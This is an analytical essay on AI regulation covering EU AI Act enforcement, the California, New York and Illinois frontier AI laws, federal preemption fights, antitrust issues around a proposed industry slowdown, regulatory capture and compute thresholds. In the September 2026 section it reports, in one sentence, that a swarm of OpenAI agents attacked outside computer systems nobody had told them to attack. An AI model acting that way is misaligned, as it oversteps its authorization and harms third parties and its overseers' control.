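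- risk ownership, which might belong to the manager who decides on a model's release;
- support and monitoring, the work of a risk officer and their staff; and
- assurance, an independent check by, for example, an internal auditor.

The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for a similar structure, but a European developer that has signed the code must describe its structure in a safety framework that goes to a regulator.

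### Signatories and enforcement

By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and Kaplan argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers had signed.

A company that refuses the code must still follow the law. Meta must document its models, respect copyright and manage systemic risks, but it has to show its compliance in its own way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

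The duties for new general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

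The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems, as distinct from models, that it supervises itself, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve data. A company that obstructs an investigation may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so.

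The amendment also lets a company under investigation offer commitments to fix the problem. The AI Office can reject these commitments or make them binding, and can reopen the case if the company breaks them. The AI Office must publish its decisions, including the company's name and any penalty. Unlike with the White House promises, a regulator would then judge whether the company had kept its commitments. But after only four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell how the AI Office will use its powers, particularly against a large American company whose government opposes strict rules.

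### Standards and the code compared

| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Experts appointed through national standards bodies | Independent chairs |
| Who can take part | Members of a national body, often for a fee, and anyone during the public enquiry | Anyone accepted as a participant, with extra workshops for developers |
| What outsiders can see | Little before the public enquiry | Every main draft |
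| Speed | Requested in May 2023, and none cited for the Act by February 2026 | Drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025, two months late |
| Who can refuse the text | National bodies and the Commission | The Commission, with the member states |
| Effect of following it | Presumption of compliance, once cited | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption |

The code was written much faster than the harmonised standards, but it was an easier task. Its chairs wrote for a few dozen developers of similar products, while JTC 21 has to cover hiring programs, medical devices and border controls. The code could also be less exact. An assessor must be able to check a product against a harmonised standard, and under the Commission's criteria its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, whereas much of the code works as a management-based rule.

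The code gave the general public better access than JTC 21 did, but treated participants less equally. JTC 21 gives company experts no formal privilege, but membership fees, travel and years of meetings favour experts whose employers pay. Giorgi said that collecting her members' comments while attending the meetings was a full-time job. EU grants reduce this difference but do not remove it. The Commission's grants for all standards work, of which AI is only a part, averaged €366,000 a year for the ETUC and €1.37 million for ANEC, which represents consumers.

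A weak standard would do more damage than a weak code. Once finished, the standard would protect a company that followed it, at least until a member state or the European Parliament objected and the Commission withdrew the citation. Under a weak code, the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. The 2026 amendment widened this difference by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, on the ground that codes have only limited legal effect.

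Capture of the standards would therefore matter more, and outsiders have seen less of how experts wrote them. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is good evidence that it can refuse what large companies want. But refusing a complete set of European standards in 2027 will be harder, because companies will be waiting for them and the new deadline will be close.

The code may also be temporary. Under the Act, developers can rely on it only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. If the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write one, the drafting will move from chairs who published their drafts to a committee that keeps its drafts confidential.

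## American AI bills and what companies asked of them

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but the United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Legislatures publish successive versions of each bill, and companies often publish their letters about it, so outsiders can compare what a company asked for with what changed in the text.

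### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models that used a very large amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to

- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted copy;
- be able to shut down the model and every copy they controlled;
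- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage;
- hire an outside auditor every year; and
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The duty of reasonable care was the bill's most important part. If criminals had used a model to disable hospital computers across the state, causing $600 million in damage, the attorney general could have sued the developer. A court would then have asked whether the developer had taken the precautions a careful developer would take. Following a weak safety plan would not have been enough to meet this duty, so it addressed the main weakness of a management-based rule.

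Most of the industry opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle these risks. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision in its letter. Meta, which releases the weights of some models for anyone to download, argued that developers would stop doing this if they could be liable for what strangers did with a model. Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. So did several Democratic members of Congress and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, although Li had recently founded a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz backed.

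The bill also had supporters inside the industry, including Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it as well.

In a July letter, Anthropic proposed changing the bill to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe, when a court would consider the quality of the company's safety plan. In August legislators removed the agency and allowed fines only after harm or when a threat was imminent, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop dangerous conduct earlier. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but stopped short of endorsing it. In a 2026 exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei said the company had been "ambivalent"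 about the bill and had objected that its cost threshold was too low.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That argument would be a good reason to pass a broader law, but it fits poorly with the law Newsom signed a year later, which also depends on size.

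### SB 53 in California

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on what to do instead. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the hospital example, the state could fine the company for breaking its own framework, but not for having a weak one. The victims could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, as they could have under SB 1047.

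A summer 2025 draft of the California bill would have required outside audits from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in September, and Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later. In August OpenAI (2025) had written to Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". It wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law grants only a small part of this by letting state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own.

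### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law. The amended act dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

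Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Duty to follow the company's own published framework | New York: similar to SB 53 |
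| Shutdown | Must be able to stop training and every copy the developer controls | No requirement | New York: no requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Illinois: every year from 2028. New York: none |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | New York: within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | New York: $1 million, then $3 million |

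The next table lists the main changes to the bills and who had argued for them.

| Change | Who had argued for it |
|---|---|
| SB 1047: no new state agency | Anthropic |
| SB 1047: fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| SB 1047: shutdown duty covers only copies the developer controls | Supporters of open models |
| SB 53: a federal reporting rule can replace the state's | OpenAI, which wanted more than this |
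| SB 53: no outside audits | Technology companies that had opposed compulsory audits in earlier disputes |
| RAISE Act: lower fines and no ban on risky releases | Technology trade groups that had opposed the stricter bill |

### Did companies weaken the state laws?

The rules became weaker. If a company spent $200 million on computing to train a model, then broke the law in a way that led to a disaster, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that must publish a framework.

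It is harder to show that companies caused this. Newsom said publicly before the veto that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", especially on open models, which was one of the industry's arguments. But academics and members of Congress made the same argument, and Newsom's expert group then gave him an independent reason to prefer transparency rules. SB 1047 is also a weak benchmark for the public interest, because it never became law. A second bill as strict might well have been vetoed too, leaving California with neither law.

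New York offers better evidence of capture that weakens a law. Its legislature had voted for the higher fines and the ban on risky releases, but both were dropped while Governor Hochul was considering the bill. Matching California's law had a public benefit, since companies could follow one set of rules. But New York kept its own 72-hour reporting deadline, so officials evidently did not think the two laws had to be identical. It is reasonable to suspect that industry pressure helped lower the fines, but the negotiations were private, so outsiders don't know which argument persuaded Hochul.

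Illinois is evidence that industry does not control the process everywhere. OpenAI fought SB 1047, but its policy agenda now supports all three state laws, including the one that requires audits. In return, the company asks the federal government, in its frontier safety blueprint, to build a national framework on those laws. Companies that expect a national law have good reason to help choose the laws it will be modeled on.

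### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for preemption in a submission by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI proposed a voluntary framework that would set no rules but give companies "a single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government. The proposal would have freed companies from state duties without giving them federal ones.

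In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a large budget bill. Amodei opposed the ban in a newspaper article. According to *In 10 years, all bets are off*, he sympathised with the worry about inconsistent laws but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. State attorneys general from both parties also opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against removal.

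Supporters of preemption tried again late in 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so SB 53 still took effect in January 2026. By June the White House and Congress were discussing limits on state AI laws in exchange for child-safety legislation, but they had no agreement or bill text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

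The patchwork argument has some merit. Fortune cited a count of 741 pending state AI bills in March 2025, and a small company that sells hiring software nationwide could struggle to follow dozens of different rules on discrimination. But most bills never become law, and many of these had nothing to do with catastrophic risks. The three frontier laws are similar and apply mainly to companies with large legal departments. A developer can meet both California's and New York's ordinary deadlines by reporting every serious incident within 72 hours.

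Some executives changed their minds about federal rules in 2026. The Trump administration had restricted exports of Anthropic's technology and managed the launch of a new OpenAI model without any formal system. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which executives at frontier companies called this more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Companies may want binding rules because such rules also limit what officials can do to them.

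### The bills of September 2026

Congress considered several bills that September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, failed to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026).

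On 29 September, the day the White House accord was signed, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported its main terms. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to

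- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
- adopt safety plans; and
- report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that a federal law must also address the patchwork of state laws. He also did not want Congress to legislate hastily.

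The complaint about haste was fair, because the bill did not yet have a number. Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the same day that the talks had stalled. The objection benefited companies that preferred no federal law, but no public record shows that one asked Cruz to make it. Some Republicans wanted binding rules. Josh Hawley of Missouri called that day for compulsory testing of frontier models before release.

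### What the companies asked for in September 2026

Amodei had already called in June for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. OpenAI followed on 9 September, when Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state bills until Congress acted. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), OpenAI wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and checks that a model must pass before release.

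Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
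2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises a legal problem under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If two carmakers agreed not to improve their engines for a year, they would probably break this law, because their customers would lose the benefit of competition. Two AI companies that agreed to delay better models could face the same charge, even if they had good safety reasons.

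Amodei wrote that some coordination would need government support. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), his essay asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for an exemption, and Lehane confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, using these public statements as their evidence of an illegal agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) noted that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. American courts have long protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, so companies may ask together for a law that slows them all down, but they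 may not agree privately to slow down.

The scope of the requested antitrust exemption is in dispute. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower bill, introduced in July by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, that would cover only sharing information about threats. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. An exemption for sharing test results would pose little risk to competition, but one that let companies decide together when to release products could do a great deal of harm.

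The companies disagree with each other about state law, and are sometimes inconsistent themselves. Anthropic opposed the 2025 ban. OpenAI supports state bills, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism", but as Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, its president helps fund a political group that wants to override state AI laws. These donations are not company policy, but they give state legislators a reason to doubt that OpenAI's support will last.

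### Objections from left and right

The law professor Zephyr Teachout, a progressive critic of monopolies, argued in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that a new regulator, an antitrust exemption and limits on state law would all free AI companies from laws that already apply to everyone else. She thinks new agencies are easier to control than old laws. She wants companies to face ordinary lawsuits and state attorneys general, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection, so that the capture of one federal agency would not disable the whole system.

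This is a good argument against replacing state laws with a single regulator. But it treats the industry as more united than it is, since Anthropic opposed the ban on state laws that Teachout counts among the industry's demands. Lawsuits also come after the damage. A company that owed many times its total value for a disaster would go bankrupt before it paid, so the threat of liability alone may not make it careful enough.

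In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow.

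Conservatives made a similar case. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". The radio host Erick Erickson quoted him in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) and complained that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits would. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) called "capture" the wrong word because big business was the "father" of the proposed regulations.

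Teachout and Erickson disagree about much else, but both want AI companies to pay for the harm they cause. SB 1047 came closer to requiring this than any law that has passed, and most of the large developers opposed it. Anthropic's record is more mixed than Erickson suggests. Its 2024 letter opposed penalizing companies before a disaster happened but accepted that a court should judge their precautions afterwards.

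### Do safety rules keep rivals out?

Sacks and others accuse safety-minded companies of what amounts to regulatory capture that keeps competitors out. They say Anthropic exaggerates dangers to obtain rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of cheap generics could not enter the market.

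Erickson argues that audits are a fixed cost. A $2 million annual audit, for example, would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion. A rule requiring every developer to buy one would protect the largest firms, whether or not they intended it.

The state laws avoid most of this problem because they exempt small companies from the expensive duties. Amodei's main defence in his reply to Baker is that Anthropic tries to support rules like these, which slow the leading companies but not their challengers. He overstates the point when he writes that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. But a start-up with an ordinary model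 has no duties under the law, which is the opposite of the licensing rules that Stigler described.

An exemption for small companies does not protect every rival. Meta earns far more than $500 million and can easily afford an audit, but a federal rule restricting open models could hurt it, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Erickson considers Meta's open models the main competition for Anthropic and OpenAI. A law that copies a company's existing practice costs that company less than it costs competitors. Anthropic, for example, had published a safety framework two years before SB 53 required one.

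Amodei says his preferred way of pacing would hold back only the best models, which would help challengers catch up. Once they caught up, the same limits would apply to them, and the leaders would still have their customers and could spend less on the race. Such an agreement could therefore hurt customers even if it kept no competitor out, which is the harm the antitrust suit alleges.

Erickson's column cites, as evidence of motive, that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. Sacks adds that METR, the non-profit evaluator that Amodei suggested, has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The METR ties deserve more weight. Legislators could reduce the problem by having someone other than the companies choose and pay the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment.

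The donations are weaker evidence. Both men supported work on AI risks before Anthropic existed, so their investment does not explain their interest. The Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from Moskovitz's philanthropy, organised the November statement against Anthropic. If the funding was meant to buy favourable regulation for Anthropic, it had little success.

So far the state laws do not show the harmful shift needed to find entry-barrier capture, and no federal approval system exists. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress. On 1 December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The charge of capture would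 become much more serious if Congress wrote such a law and it imposed the same costs on small developers, restricted open models without evidence of danger, or let Anthropic's associates decide whether its competitors could release their products.

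## Computing-power thresholds and the problem of rules that go out of date

California's frontier AI law and the EU's rules for the most powerful models use a fixed amount of computing power to decide which models to cover. The pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it, is especially serious here, because better training methods can, within a year, change what a model trained with that much computing power can do.

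How fast a rule goes out of date depends largely on how specific it is. The general law that Dickinson prefers, such as the law of fraud, can last for centuries because deceiving a customer is fraud whether the lie comes in a letter or from a chatbot. But a company can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10^26 operations, and it cannot easily predict what a court will consider careless. Lawmakers who choose a number gain that certainty, but someone has to keep the number up to date.

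### Why lawmakers count operations

An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers over and over, and the count of operations measures how much computing the training takes. If 10,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second, they would need about 12 days to reach 10^25 and almost four months to reach 10^26.

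| Rule | Threshold | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Basic duties, and heavier ones if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |

Lawmakers chose this measure partly because models trained with more computing power tend to score better on tests. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives this as a reason to treat computing power as a useful proxy for ability. Computing power can also be estimated before training, since developers must reserve the chips in advance, whereas they can test a model for dangerous abilities only once it exists. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose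 AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before a large training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations was well above the computing power used to train the models of its day. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the best models of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but about a fifth of the American one. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

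### How an equally capable model escapes

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold in California's SB 53. A year later, it has made its training method four times as efficient and trains a new model with the same number of operations. The new model is about as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 operations using the old method. A competitor that used that many operations a year earlier had duties under the law, but this developer still has none.

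Estimates of the real rate of algorithmic progress vary. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months (a factor of about 2.8 a year) or that efficiency improves about three or four times a year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the yearly gain could be ten times or more, but different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of three to 60 times.

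The top of that range comes from a December 2025 post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. It measures how quickly the computing power needed to match an ability falls once another developer has already reached it. A commenter objected that this overstates progress, and 60 is best treated as an upper limit. The next table shows how long a capability that first took 3 × 10^26 operations would remain above each threshold.

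| Efficiency gain per year | Falls to California's line (10^26) | Falls to the EU's line (10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10 times | 6 months | 18 months |
| 60 times | 3 months | 10 months |

Even the slowest of these rates is faster than a typical revision of the American grid standards. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones, so a developer with few chips may take longer to match a frontier model than the table suggests.

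### How ordinary models come to exceed an old line

Developers also keep buying more computing power. Epoch AI's middle projection has the computing power used in the largest training run growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate, the largest run would be almost 100 times bigger after three years, and a threshold that only the leading developers could reach at the start would be about 1% of its size.

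By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, including one from the Saudi oil company Aramco, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Many developers do not publish the number of operations, and when Epoch AI inferred it from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models at the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts date from 2025 or earlier and extend past trends, but both show a fixed threshold covering many more models.

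If a company trained a customer-service model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 2028, when the best models used several hundred times as many, EU law would presume that its model posed systemic risk. The company could argue that the model was far from the most advanced, but it would have to supply the evidence, and the duties would apply while the Commission considered the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the presumption misses a risky one, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Both processes require staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement was about to begin.

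*The Closing Window* argues that governments must lower a computing-power threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. By contrast, France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

How a threshold should change depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise as the frontier advances, while one meant to identify models that could help somebody build a biological weapon should fall as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission interprets this as a level that moves as those models improve. That keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but a model that could help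 build a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when better models exist. Better defences might reduce the danger by then, but the release of a more capable model would not.

### Reasoning and training on another model's answers

Computing power also matters after training. Many recent models work through a problem before they answer, or make several attempts and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons longer before answering. None of the training thresholds he reviewed counts the computation used after training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Thresholds based only on training computation therefore miss an increasingly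 important source of ability.

A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which is known as distillation. If the large model took 10^26 operations to train, the small one might acquire much of its ability with a tiny fraction of that. The EU guidelines therefore count the original model's computing power toward the distilled model's total, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. A developer that generates private training data must also count the computing power used to produce it. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing power used for all 100.

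But the developer does not have to count the computing used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A company could therefore train on AI-generated answers that others had posted online and count only its own computing.

Modified models raise a similar problem. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that is more than 10^25. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with extra training, typically needs less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The rule protects small businesses that adapt models for ordinary uses, but it would also exempt a company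 that removed a model's safeguards with little computation.

The same paper quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari's more moderate conclusion fits the evidence better. He would keep thresholds as a first filter and add checks on how people use the models.

### Who can update the rule

Each way of keeping a threshold current gives somebody the power to change it, and therefore gives industry somebody to persuade.

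| Remedy | Who can change the rule | How industry could influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment by the regulator | In the EU, the Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Lobby the Commission or a national government |
| Yearly review | In California, the legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Supply evidence to the department, or oppose the bill that would carry out its advice |
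| Revenue test | The legislature | Bargain over the amount |
| Rules for the company instead of the model | Whoever defines which companies count | Bargain over the definition, or move work to a separate company |
| Expiry date | Whoever must renew the rule | Delay renewal until the rule lapses |
| Licensed private regulators | The government for the required results, the private regulator for the methods | Choose a lenient regulator, or threaten to leave a strict one |

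The EU has the strongest power of amendment and has been slow to use it. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025 it was planning to brief member states on an update, which Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The text still had the 2023 number in late July, days before enforcement began.

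France and Germany's position shows how companies could gain from an update without lobbying Brussels themselves, though it is not evidence that companies asked for it. The Commission also had a reason to hesitate, because companies that had planned for one threshold would have to adjust to another.

California gave up most of its power to update its rules. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which was vetoed, would have required a state agency to revise the definition of covered models by regulation every year, with a board's approval. A draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

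Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature each year. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), calls the law "designed to evolve", but the threshold will change only if legislators pass another bill.

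The committee's list does not show which opponents asked for this concession. There is also a democratic case for it, since elected legislators should arguably decide whom a law covers. But anyone who opposed the attorney general's power and later complains that the threshold is out of date would be complaining about a result of their own advice. The department must also align its recommendations with federal definitions, so companies that obtain a narrow definition in Washington could influence California's too.

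A revenue test depends much less on technology. Legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 to spare smaller start-ups, and by September they had raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The test handles the customer-service example well if that company is small. But revenue measures a company's size rather than the danger of its models. A start-up that raised $2 billion from investors and earned almost nothing could train a model as powerful as any on the market and still escape California's heavier duties.

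Rules that apply to a whole company would avoid arguments about which model crossed which line, and could cover models that a developer uses only internally. The non-profit evaluator METR planned a similar approach. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it would assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity" rather than for a single model. However, such rules may miss a small company that copies a dangerous ability through distillation. A regulator that deals regularly with the same few companies is also more exposed to cultural capture.

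The effect of an expiry date depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. If the whole rule disappears, companies that dislike it need only delay its renewal. If only the threshold lapses and a stricter default replaces it, they have a reason to help officials choose a better threshold. The TSA's pipeline directives show the benefit of regular renewal, because the agency had to revisit the text each time and improved it.

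### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, first proposed their "regulatory markets" in 2019. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements, and that industry standards leave political choices to people whom voters cannot remove. Their system divides the work:

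1. The government sets the required result, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments that a bank's AI system may approve.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and show that their methods can achieve it. One might sample the bank's transactions automatically.
3. The government requires each bank to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the bank chooses which one.
4. The government audits the private regulators against the required result.

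A private regulator could change its tests in a week without a new law. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper ways to meet the government's standard. But companies may prefer the most lenient regulator, so the system depends on the government's audits. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more honestly when factories no longer chose and paid them, which suggests that this danger is serious.

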